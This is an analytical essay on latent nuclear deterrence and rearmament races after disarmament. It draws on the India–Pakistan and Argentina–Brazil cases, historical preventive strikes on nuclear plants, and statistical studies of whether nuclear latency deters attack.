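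Suppose that rebuilding depends on five links, such as a factory, a warhead store, an assembly plant, a port and a command system, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all five survive is only 59 per cent. If the country duplicates every link, and the attacker's successes are independent of one another, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. This is again only an illustration, but it shows why an assured response would be possible, though still expensive, for a rich country.

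Few writers dispute the need to protect the plants a country would use to rebuild its weapons. George Perkovich and James Acton raise the issue in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which prompted much of the recent discussion, and Schell called for a response that no first strike could prevent. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two physicists who have advised the US government, think modern tunnelling makes protection fairly easy, since a country could bury its plants deep underground in many places. Ford replies that the country must also be able to bring the parts together from separate tunnels and command the finished weapons. Very deep tunnels might also withstand everything except nuclear weapons designed to penetrate the earth, which would give a country that rearmed first a reason to build those weapons and use them.

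Even a conventional attack could cripple the factories, so Glaser concludes that a disarmament agreement would also have to limit the conventional forces that threatened them. That would make the negotiation much larger, and the United States, which relies heavily on such forces, would probably resist the limits.

### Missile defence

Defences against missiles and bombers seem a natural remedy because they could stop the few weapons a cheat might have. Schell favoured them in *The Abolition*, where he imagined a violator with a small, secret and untested force facing a large, well-tested defence. Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist, argued that defences could also protect the factories that other countries needed in order to respond. In 2007 Ford argued on behalf of the Bush administration that defences would make cheating less useful and would buy time even if a violator could eventually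 overcome them.

But a defence also protects the country that cheats. Suppose a country needs to be able to land five warheads to deter its rival, and can build one every two days. Without defences, it needs ten days of production. If the rival can shoot down 80 per cent of incoming warheads, the country needs 25 warheads, which take 50 days to build. Glaser therefore treats an advantage in defence as an advantage in rearmament. He thinks rivals would find it at least as hard to match their defences as their factories, because the systems are complicated and nobody knows how well they would work.

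Michael Brown, another contributor to Mazarr's book, thought that countries might have to ban missile defences so that small rebuilt arsenals could still deter. Müller suggested allowing them but keeping each country's defences well below the number of missiles that all the others could assemble together. His plan depends on those countries rebuilding and combining their forces against the violator, which would be hard for former rivals to do during a crisis. Defences seem most useful against a small country with a few bombs, but between great powers they could easily make the race harder to judge.

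### When more countries join

A disarmed world would contain many possible competitors. According to the foreword to Mazarr's 1997 book, three dozen or more countries were technically able to build nuclear weapons. Brad Roberts, another contributor, described the danger of "wildfire" proliferation, in which countries that saw others preparing to rebuild would prepare too, alarming still more countries.

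In this game, a few more rivals can change a country's decision. In the crisis with *L* at 9, a country needs to be 80 per cent confident that nobody will leave it behind. One rival that is 95 per cent likely to hold meets that standard. With five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold is only 77 per cent. Their decisions would not be independent, though, and alarm in one country would probably spread to others.

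Allies pose a particular difficulty because many now rely on American nuclear weapons. Waltz noted that people doubted the United States would risk nuclear war for its allies even when it had thousands of warheads, and he thought a promise backed only by factories would convince nobody abroad. Drell and Jeanloz disagree, and think countries unable to rebuild could plausibly rely on the protection of an ally that could. The answer probably varies by country. Glaser suggests that Japan might fear China would hide or reacquire nuclear weapons, and Japan already has much of what it would need to build its own.

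Schell thought the balance in a disarmed world would probably be simpler than the Cold War's. This seems wrong if dozens of countries have to watch each other's factories, though the high cost of plants that could survive an attack might keep most of them out of a serious race. Disarmament would also give other countries a stronger reason to act together. Glaser argues that one cheat would endanger everybody, so governments that now tolerate proliferation would be more willing to stop it with conventional force. The RAND study found such enforcement conceivable against a country like North Korea but very hard to imagine against Russia or China.

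### Compared with standing arsenals

Bollfrass's final argument against Schelling is that a disarmed world could be unstable and still be safer than the present one, in which a war could begin with thousands of weapons ready to fire. Even Ford thinks it wrong to compare virtual arsenals with an imagined world of deep peace. Schelling thought standing arsenals had a fairly good record. When he wrote, nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years, although by his count some eight wars in that period had involved a nuclear power. He did not want to trade this "nuclear quiet" for a world in which a short race to rebuild could become every former nuclear power's main concern.

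Comparing the dangers of an armed world and a disarmed one depends on both how likely a nuclear war is and how large it would be. If a war between standing arsenals used 1,000 weapons and one between hastily rebuilt arsenals used ten, the disarmed world would suffer fewer nuclear explosions on average unless nuclear war were at least 100 times as likely there. Nobody has a good estimate of either likelihood. The war between rebuilt arsenals might also grow beyond ten weapons, since the factories would still be running.

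Glaser's argument does not require such estimates. He says that rivals would disarm only if their relations were extremely good, in which case they would be in no danger of nuclear war anyway and would gain little by disarming. Disarmament might even harm their relations, because each would have to worry about small disputes that it could ignore if it still had weapons. But Roger Speed, who commented on Glaser's paper in the same volume, points out that accidents and unauthorised launches can cause a nuclear war even when relations are good. Disarmament would reduce that risk, because a country with no assembled weapons cannot launch one by mistake.

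Small arsenals would avoid some of the problems on both sides. Glaser suggests that the United States might keep somewhere between many tens and a couple of hundred warheads. A rival's hidden bombs would then matter less, and a country that fell behind in a race could still strike back, provided its weapons could survive an attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a study of mathematical models, finds nearly complete disarmament hazardous if countries depend on retaliation for their security, but concludes that reductions to moderate levels would not increase the chance of war and might well lower it. Small arsenals would still carry the risk of accidents, and the countries that kept them would still have to persuade everyone else to go without nuclear weapons.

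Schelling suggested, without much confidence, that countries on the brink of a race might reach a similar position by negotiation. They could sign a crash "rearmament agreement" under which each would build a minimum deterrent, using the inspectors who had previously checked that nobody had one. The agreement would have to be ready before the crisis, because in the example above the leader finishes its first weapon only 40 days after the rival decides to respond.

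## Two pairs of latent rivals: India and Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil

No two countries have ever given up their nuclear weapons and then raced to rebuild them. The closest cases are pairs of rivals that could each build a bomb but held back for years. India and Pakistan were such a pair until both tested weapons in May 1998. Argentina and Brazil were another, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

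### What India and Pakistan could assemble

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani, 1998) describes the device as so unwieldy that only a transport aircraft could have carried it. Government scientists soon began making more plutonium cores like the one they had tested, but in the early 1980s India still had no weapon built to military standards.

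Pakistan built a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta from European blueprints and smuggled parts. In the early 1980s, according to the Nuclear Museum, it began "cold tests" of a device without its fissile material. Under the Pressler Amendment, a 1985 US law, Pakistan could receive aid only if the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify this, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had ordered, as Senator Larry Pressler recalled in the Congressional Record (1995).

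The Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001), a website on the history of these weapons, reports that Pakistan's nuclear progress persuaded Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi to order an arsenal in March 1989, though Kampani puts the decision in 1988. By 1990, according to the Archive, India had about two dozen unassembled weapons. In 1993 the CIA still believed that neither country "maintains assembled or deployed nuclear bombs", according to Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993). Both accounts can be true, because the weapons the Archive describes were unassembled.

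### The crises of 1986–87 and 1990

In the winter of 1986–87 India held a very large military exercise, Brasstacks, near the Pakistani border. Pakistan moved forces in response, and for some weeks war seemed possible. In early 1990 the two countries came close to war again, this time over an uprising in Indian Kashmir. The journalist Seymour Hersh later claimed that Pakistan had secretly put its nuclear weapons on alert. According to The Diplomat's *The Forgotten India-Pakistan Nuclear Crisis* (2015), President Bush was convinced that Pakistan was about to use a nuclear weapon, and sent his adviser Robert Gates to both countries.

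In *Nuclear deterrence in South Asia* (1995), the political scientist Devin Hagerty examined Hersh's story and found little to support it. He thought war had been possible in 1990 but that nuclear capability had helped prevent it. His later book, *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares the two crises. In 1987 the countries nearly fought, partly because Pakistan's capability was still emerging. In 1990 both knew a war might become nuclear and were more careful. Hagerty found few signs that either had prepared a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

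Hagerty's explanation contradicts the theory of rearmament races, which holds that hidden weapons make moving first tempting. He argues that if neither side knows how many weapons the other has, or where it keeps the parts, neither can be confident of destroying them all. He also thinks that new nuclear states would aim at cities rather than at each other's weapons, which would give them less reason to fire quickly.

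Steve Fetter disagreed. In *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis* (1996), he compares Hagerty's confidence to that of NASA managers who took 24 successful space shuttle launches as proof of safety. To use hypothetical numbers, if each crisis had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would still have been an 81 per cent chance that both ended without one. At a 1 per cent risk, the chance would have been 98 per cent. Two crises without nuclear war therefore hardly help to distinguish a dangerous arrangement from a fairly safe one.

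Fetter also doubted that secrecy makes countries careful, because it might lead a government to underestimate its opponent and take more risks. He accepted that unassembled weapons are unlikely to go off by accident, but argued that they survive an attack only if the enemy does not know where the parts are. He saw no hard evidence that India and Pakistan would always refrain from targeting each other's weapons.

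It is also uncertain whether nuclear weapons mattered much in either crisis. Chari (2003), in *Nuclear Crisis, Escalation Control, and Deterrence in South Asia*, calls the evidence tenuous. He notes that Pakistan, as the weaker side, tends to credit its bomb with restraining India, and that this belief raises the standing of the army, which controls the bomb. Munir Ahmad Khan, a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, made such a claim in Johnson and Lewis's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), citing 22 years without open hostilities. But that peace began after the 1971 war, when Pakistan was many years from a bomb, so something else must have kept the peace at first. American diplomacy may also have helped prevent a war in 1990.

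Hagerty's comparison of the crises still gives his theory some support, because India and Pakistan became more careful as their nuclear capability grew, as the theory predicts. But the comparison rests on two crises with different causes, and the leaders may also have been more careful because the 1987 crisis had frightened them.

### Non-weaponized and recessed deterrence

George Perkovich, who ran a private foundation's programme on nuclear dangers, wanted to formalize this situation in an agreement. He proposed "non-weaponized deterrence" in 1993 and set it out in more detail in Johnson and Lewis's volume. India and Pakistan would promise not to assemble or deploy nuclear weapons, but would keep the materials and knowledge to build them if a nuclear-capable enemy threatened either country.

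Perkovich would have started with missiles and specially modified aircraft, because inspectors can see them. The two countries would then agree how much preparation to allow. They could keep fissile material and non-nuclear parts but not finished cores, although he admitted that nobody could be sure of finding a hidden core. Finally, the rules would leave as much time as possible between each step, from a crisis to the decision to build, assembly and launch, so that outsiders could mediate.

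Perkovich considered missiles the greatest danger, because a sudden missile attack could destroy the parts before their owner assembled them. He also anticipated the objection that two countries so close to the bomb would always be unstable. He replied that countries whose relations were bad enough to make cheating likely would never have reached the agreement. That is probably true, but it also means that the countries that most needed the plan would find it hardest to adopt.

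"Recessed deterrence", an Indian idea, sounds similar. Air Commodore Jasjit Singh, who directed a defence institute in New Delhi, explained it in Frontline's *The challenges of strategic defence* (1998), a month before that year's nuclear tests. India would keep warheads, delivery systems and infrastructure ready enough to deploy rapidly, without building finished weapons. Singh thought India should tell an adversary that it would move to a working arsenal if its security worsened, rather than stay ambiguous.

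Singh was mainly concerned about China, so he thought India needed missiles with a range of up to 5,000 kilometres. He thought a reliable force might take another ten years, and wanted four to six test flights a year. Perkovich wanted to ban such missiles and slow everything down, while Singh wanted India to be able to deploy faster. The programme Singh described would probably have alarmed Pakistan, even if India had said it was aimed at China.

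Singh cited estimates that India would have at least 250 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 2000, enough for some 50 bombs. In 1995, Khan had already credited India with 500 kilograms. Pakistan's experts may therefore have believed that India's arsenal was about twice the size India's own strategists were discussing.

### Were the weapons still only potential?

Kampani concluded from information released after the 1998 tests that neither idea had described India's position correctly. By his account, India had made its devices small and rugged enough for aircraft, and by 1989 the air force had modified planes and perfected ways of dropping the devices. He considered India a secret nuclear power from 1990.

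Kampani (2014), in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, finds that India could not deliver a weapon reliably until 1994 or 1995, and that its weapons were not ready for military use until 1999. The main reason for the delay was secrecy, which Indian leaders kept because they feared American sanctions. *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (Kampani, 2014) explains that nobody had asked the air force to assess the French Mirage 2000 for nuclear missions when India bought it, and engineers then struggled to fit the bomb to its computerised controls. Officials wrote some plans in pencil and destroyed them after the meeting. Kampani's evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews, because the Indian archives are closed, but it includes a detailed account of what went wrong.

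If the later dates are right, India was closer to a virtual arsenal in 1990 than Kampani first thought, with parts for bombs but no dependable way to deliver them. But neither country could know this about the other, and they had nothing like the inspections in Perkovich's plan. Burr (2015) shows in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* that alarms in those years about an Indian attack on Kahuta worried American officials too. After these alarms, India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear plants. It required them to exchange lists of the plants' locations but gave neither side a right to visit them.

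### The tests of 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee told President Clinton that India had acted because of its border dispute with China and Chinese help for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Kampani finds this unconvincing, because relations with China had been improving and India already had a deterrent. He blames Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, which wanted to make the bomb its own cause, and scientists who wanted money and prestige. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* notes that the BJP led a weak coalition of 13 parties and had been in power only since March.

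Domestic politics probably explains the timing of India's tests better than it explains the wish to test. India had planned a test in 1982–83, and a government of the rival Congress party authorised one in 1995 but did not carry it out. The Hindu points to two treaties: members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, and the test-ban treaty of 1996 threatened to close India's nuclear option for good. A state that depends on being able to build weapons later may decide to act if it expects to lose that ability.

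This history only partly fits the theory of races. The two countries reacted to each other, but 24 years passed between India's first test and its second. The arrangement broke down in spring, when there was no crisis, and fear of a sudden Pakistani move played little part. But Pakistan then responded only 15 days after the last Indian test. Open arsenals did not bring calm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the Kargil conflict a year later and militarised crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025.

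### How Argentina and Brazil settled

In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil looked likely to follow a similar course. Both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Argentina was secretly building its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and working on reprocessing at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret "parallel" programme alongside the civilian one, which included the navy's centrifuges and laboratory work on reprocessing. In 1986 the Brazilian press revealed deep shafts at an air force base at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which looked like a nuclear test site.

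The settlement between Argentina and Brazil began with a dispute over the Paraná river. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam upstream of Argentina, and in 1979 the three countries agreed how to share the water. In 1980 the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation, which gave their engineers a reason to work together. Argentina then told Brazil's president about its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu shortly before announcing it publicly in November 1983. Brazil likewise told Argentina about its own enrichment before announcing it in 1987.

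By then both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. In 1985 they issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy and set up a working group of diplomats and technical experts. The presidents then began to visit the plants that had caused suspicion. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, Alfonsín attended the opening of the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney saw the laboratory at Ezeiza that November.

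A presidential tour let the visitors judge the size of a plant and talk to the people who ran it, though it could not prove that nobody had diverted any plutonium. A government planning to build a bomb quickly and in secret was also unlikely to show its rival where the centrifuges were. The visits gave each president something to lose, since he would have been humiliated if his neighbour had later deceived him.

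Their successors turned the visits into an inspection system. In November 1990 the two countries announced a common system to account for nuclear material, and in July 1991 they signed a treaty that allowed only peaceful uses. They also gave up "peaceful" nuclear explosions, because the device needed for one is in effect a bomb. The treaty created a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

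ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They check that all the nuclear material is accounted for. If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships out 30, it should have 110 left, apart from small losses and measurement errors. Inspectors from the other country's nuclear industry know how such a plant works and have a reason to look closely. But two friendly governments might cover for each other, and an agreement of December 1991 added IAEA inspections. Neither country had to give up enrichment, so both kept much of their latency.

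### Low enmity and civilian rule

Some historians doubt that Argentina and Brazil were ever in a nuclear race. In March 2012, Argentine and Brazilian negotiators met scholars in Rio de Janeiro for a workshop that became the book *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler). The Wilson Center, which helped to organise the workshop, describes the settlement between the two countries as a "leap of faith" that averted a competitive spiral. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) draws on the same meeting and related evidence but concludes nearly the opposite, that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one.

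The second view seems closer to the truth. The two countries had not fought each other since 1852, and Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London during the Falklands war. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) finds that the Brazilian officers who wanted an eventual weapon never gained much influence. The navy, which won the contest for money and control, wanted reactors for submarines and argued against a bomb.

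Civilian rule helped, but the process began under military governments, which settled the dispute over the dam and signed the 1980 agreement. Civilian rule probably mattered more later, when presidents had to open military plants to a neighbour. Stuenkel (2015), in *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry*, gives more weight to secret diplomacy and trust-building in the 1980s, which he thinks changed a rivalry that had dominated the region since the 19th century. Both explanations may be right, because low enmity made the visits possible and the visits then made further cooperation safer.

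### What separates the two pairs

| | India and Pakistan | Argentina and Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Three wars by 1971 and a continuing dispute over Kashmir | No war since 1852; main dispute settled in 1979 |
| Outside nuclear threat | China, for India | None to either from a neighbour, though Argentina fought Britain in 1982 |
| Secrecy | High until 1998 | High at first, then advance notice and visits |
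| Inspection | Lists of plants, no visits | Mutual inspection from the early 1990s, joined by the IAEA |
| Result | Both tested in 1998 | Both renounced nuclear explosions in 1991 |

The most important difference between the two pairs may be the threat from a third country. Argentina and Brazil could each remove most of the other's reasons for wanting a bomb, but India would still have worried about China even if Pakistan had opened every plant to Indian inspectors. Perkovich saw this problem and wanted China to move away any missiles it had near India.

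Inspection seems less likely to have caused the settlement, because ABACC came last, after 12 years of improving relations. It seems to have preserved an existing understanding by letting each country check that later governments were keeping to it. It is much less clear that inspectors could have created such an understanding between India and Pakistan.

The two pairs differ on all four conditions at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Any one of the conditions, or any combination, would fit the results equally well, and money, geography or the character of the leaders may also have mattered. A pair of bitter enemies with thorough inspections would be more informative, but neither pair fits that description. The established nuclear powers also kept their arsenals throughout, and one of them, the United States, could put pressure on both India and Pakistan. In the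 disarmed world that Schell imagined, there would be no nuclear-armed country to do so.

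## When a hedger is attacked before it can build

India came close to bombing the Pakistani enrichment plant at Kahuta a few years before the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid, which her government dropped at the last minute. The raid would have been preventive rather than pre-emptive, because India was mainly worried about what Pakistan might do later, with a bomb. Scott Silverstone explained in a talk for the Carnegie Council (2019) that a country that pre-empts strikes an enemy in the final stages of preparing an attack, whereas preventive war is "simply about fear of the future".

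### A promise nobody can enforce

Both sides lose something in a war, so two countries in a dispute usually have reason to bargain instead. Bargaining gets harder when one of them is about to become much stronger. That country can promise not to exploit its new strength, but as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know the promise will be worthless once the balance has shifted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

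In an example with invented numbers, two countries dispute territory worth 100. The stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 50 per cent chance once its rival has a bomb, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger country can therefore expect 70 if it fights now, but at most 60 from a deal with an armed rival if it waits. The rival would gladly promise it 75 for ever in return for being left to finish the bomb, and both would do better than by fighting. But the rival could break that promise once it had the bomb, so the stronger country attacks if it is sure that the bomb is coming.

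Countries rarely grow this much stronger this quickly unless they choose to. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew fast compared with the American one, but neither country used its wealth to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this choice in *Known Unknowns*. In their model, if a rival can see perfectly whether a state is arming, there is peace, because the state doesn't arm when it knows that doing so would bring an attack. If the state can hide the work, it may hope to surprise its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

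This hurts hedgers, because their remaining steps are the ones inspectors are least able to check. Openness should therefore make a hedger safer, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model secrecy could protect it. The models differ because they assume different enemies. Debs and Monteiro's rival wants to prevent a bomb, so proof that there is no bomb programme removes its motive to attack. The same proof would encourage the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, so a hedger facing both kinds of enemy has no good choice between openness and secrecy.

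### When a strike pays

An attacker must also consider how much a strike would achieve. A simple rule, offered only as an illustration, brings the main considerations together. Let *p* be the chance that the hedger arms if its rival leaves it alone, and *r* the chance that it arms after a strike. Striking costs the rival *K*, and a nuclear-armed hedger would cost it *L*. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose *pL*. If it strikes, it pays *K* and still expects to lose *rL*. A strike therefore pays when

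*p* − *r* > *K*/*L*.

When *K*/*L* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3, the rival strikes a hedger it thinks is 60 per cent likely to arm, but not one it thinks is 40 per cent likely to.

Anything that makes a hedger's plants harder to destroy raises *r*. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each plant, and any one plant could supply the material for a bomb, a hedger with one plant has a 20 per cent chance of keeping a route to the bomb, and a hedger with four has a 59 per cent chance. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Libya moved its centrifuges to a new site in 2002 because it feared a preventive strike. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant 300 feet under a mountain, but the United States still bombed it in 2025.

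Bombs also leave most of the expertise intact. Fuhrmann thinks a country with its own nuclear specialists can rebuild its plants within a few years. An attack may make it more determined to do so, particularly if its politicians had disagreed about the bomb. If anger at the strike raises *r* above *p*, the attacker has made a nuclear-armed enemy more likely, and the strike would be a mistake even if it had no other downside.

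Inspections affect *p*, which is on the other side of the rule. They lower it if they convince the rival that the hedger is not building a bomb or would be caught early if it tried. They can also raise it if they find something suspicious.

| Situation, with *K*/*L* at 0.2 | *p* | *r* | *p* − *r* | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild suspicion | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No |
| Strong suspicion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
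| Strong suspicion, plants dispersed and buried | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | No |
| The same, but the tunnels add to the suspicion | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Strong suspicion, eased by inspections | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | No |
| Strong suspicion, but a strike would unite the country behind a bomb | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 | No |

The fourth row is a problem for hedgers, because tunnels that protect a plant can also make it look like part of a weapons programme. The rule also leaves out time. A strike that only delays a bomb by five years may still seem worthwhile to a leader who hopes the hedger's government will have changed by then.

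### Attacks made and attacks considered

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find in which a country attacked another's nuclear plants or seriously considered it. They found 18 cases from 1942 to 2000 in which a country seriously considered an attack. Fuhrmann's history of the same period describes seven campaigns carried out against countries without nuclear weapons. It groups some raids together, so the two figures do not give the exact share of considered attacks that were carried out.

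| Years | Attacker | Target | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Second World War |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | No fighting between the two |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1991 | United States | Tuwaitha and other Iraqi sites | Gulf War |
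| 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Dispute over inspections |
| 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi plant with machine tools for centrifuges | Dispute over inspections |

Only the Israeli raid of 1981 was a surprise preventive attack. Four of the other campaigns were part of wars that had started for other reasons, and the attacks of 1993 and 1998 were at least partly meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. The risk to a hedger that stays out of war has therefore been much smaller than it first appears from the table.

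Several governments planned attacks and then held back. The Kennedy administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons, or saboteurs from Taiwan, against China's nuclear plants. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's plant at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the Americans did not take up the idea. The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994. All these targets, and Pakistan, went on to build the bomb or already had it. The would-be attackers were right to think that *p* was high, so they must have held back because they feared the consequences of striking or doubted that a strike would work.

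Fuhrmann and Kreps found that countries are more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, when they have a history of violent conflict with the target. Israel never bombed Algeria's nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two had not fought a major war. In 2020 Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the interpretation is correct.

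The target's form of government seems to matter too. Every non-nuclear country that suffered a strike was undemocratic, and Fuhrmann suggests that rivals find dictators harder to predict. Brent Scowcroft, the US national security adviser during the Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. But Britain and France, two of the democracies that built a bomb, were allies of the United States, the country best able to attack them, so it is hard to say whether democracy or the alliance protected them.

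Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of retaliation or of international condemnation deters attackers in general. Yet these fears seem to have mattered in some individual decisions. Indian officials were afraid that "the international community would condemn us" for bombing Kahuta, and American officials thought the military consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe. Both findings can be true if governments accept severe consequences when they feel gravely threatened, since a large *L* in the rule makes *K*/*L* small. Officials may also prefer to cite world opinion when they privately doubt that a raid would succeed.

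### Osirak and al Kibar

France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA inspected it. Iranian jets damaged it slightly in 1980, and in June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Begin said that without the raid "this country and this people would have been lost". For someone who believes that, *L* is almost unlimited, and even a modest reduction in the chance of an Iraqi bomb justifies a raid.

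The raid removed the only route to fissile material that Iraq was then pursuing. During the 1980s Iraq turned to enriching uranium, using both centrifuges and electromagnets, and built a much larger programme. Israel had needed to hit only one reactor in 1981, but by 1991 the United States had to bomb numerous sites. Many of its bombs missed, and some plants survived partly because the Americans did not know that they existed or where they were.

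The effort clearly intensified after the raid, but it is harder to establish that the raid was the cause. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, and Saddam might have expanded the programme anyway. The raid certainly delayed Iraq, which had to start again with a different technology. It also gave Iraq strong reason not to depend on a single large target. In terms of the rule, Israel probably lowered *r* for some years, but the programme that followed was much harder to destroy.

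Syria's reactor at al Kibar, which North Korea helped to build, was also a single target. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, telephoned George W. Bush and asked him to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September, and few foreign leaders complained. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide what had stood there.

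Bush and Olmert were looking at the same reactor, so they probably agreed roughly on how likely Syria was to get a bomb with or without a raid. They differed over how much a Syrian bomb would harm their countries, and how much an attack would. Syria never replaced the reactor. It had depended on foreign builders and had a less developed programme than Iraq's, and from 2011 it was in a civil war. A raid can thus end a programme, but the Syrian case is little guide to what would happen with a hedger such as Japan, or even Brazil, that can build its own plants.

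### Is the last stretch the most dangerous?

The closer a state comes to a bomb, the less time its rival has left to stop it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) use a model to explain why the rival might still wait until the state is close. In the model, a programme has an early and a late stage, and the rival only occasionally learns which stage it has reached. An early attack would give up the benefits of peace needlessly if the programme would have stalled anyway. The rival therefore attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the late stage, or when it has gone so long without news that waiting seems too dangerous.

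The longer a rival goes without news of a programme, the more likely it should think it that the programme has reached the late stage. Suppose that each year a programme in the early stage has a 20 per cent chance of passing it and, once past it, a 10 per cent chance of producing a bomb. If no bomb has appeared, the rival should put the chance of the late stage at 18 per cent after one year without news, 43 per cent after three and 59 per cent after five. One reliable report that the programme is still in the early stage returns the figure to zero. Without such a report, the rival may attack a programme that has made no progress, which Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war.

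Better intelligence makes these mistakes less likely, but it can occasionally help a state get the bomb, because a rival that gets good news waits, giving the state more chances to succeed. In the model, a state that becomes much faster at the late stage is usually *less* likely to end up with a bomb, because its rival attacks early enough to more than offset the added speed. This contrasts with Fuhrmann's view that a short path to the bomb is an advantage.

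Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises how the model fits peacetime history. Preventive attacks followed in about 6 per cent of cases in which US intelligence thought success might be four years away or less, compared with 1.9 per cent of the others. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely in the first group. The result for serious consideration is probably more reliable, because actual attacks are so rare that reclassifying one or two would shift the percentages noticeably. Bas and Coe place the two clearest preventive raids of the period, on Osirak in 1981 and al Kibar, in the group far from success, because neither target country had finished a suitable reactor.

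There was good reason to strike a reactor early, because bombing one that is running may spread radioactive material over a wide area. The potential harm from an attack therefore jumps on the day the reactor starts up. A programme also adds plants as it matures, which raises *r*. If *r* rises faster than *p*, the best time to attack comes long before the bomb is nearly ready, and a rival that misses it may do better to accept the hedger's latency. And *p* need not rise at all. Japan has become far more capable since the 1960s without seeming much more likely to build a bomb, whereas the state in Bas and Coe's model always works towards one unless a deal stops it.

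The danger of attack late in a programme can also lead to an agreement instead of a war. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that a rival will offer a state concessions to stop only if the alternative is a damaging conflict. Deals are therefore most likely either early in a programme or late, when the state seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat of immediate attack enforces it, while only sanctions back an early one. The Agreed Framework of 1994 with North Korea looks like a late deal. But a state that expects better terms later will refuse an early offer and carry on, and its rival may decide to bomb it before making a better one.

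## What the statistical studies found

The raids on Osirak and al Kibar show that a nuclear programme can get a country bombed, but they don't show whether latency makes countries safer on average. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing dozens of countries over more than half a century. To do this they need to know which countries were latent in which years, and the early lists were poor. One index, based on signs of scientific and industrial capacity such as a research reactor, gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material.

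In 2015 Fuhrmann and a colleague published a better list, the Nuclear Latency dataset, covering 1939 to 2012. They searched public sources on all 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and included an enrichment or reprocessing plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and ten of those countries later built nuclear weapons. About two-fifths of the plants were only laboratories, and 21 of the countries had built at least one plant in secret.

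### Do other countries pick fewer fights with latent states?

The 2015 study also used the list for a first test of deterrence. For each year from 1945 to 2000, it examined whether one country in a pair had started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening or using force. A country without nuclear weapons counted as latent if it had at least one working plant. After allowing for distance, alliances, military strength, rivalry and type of government, the study found that a latent country was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute.

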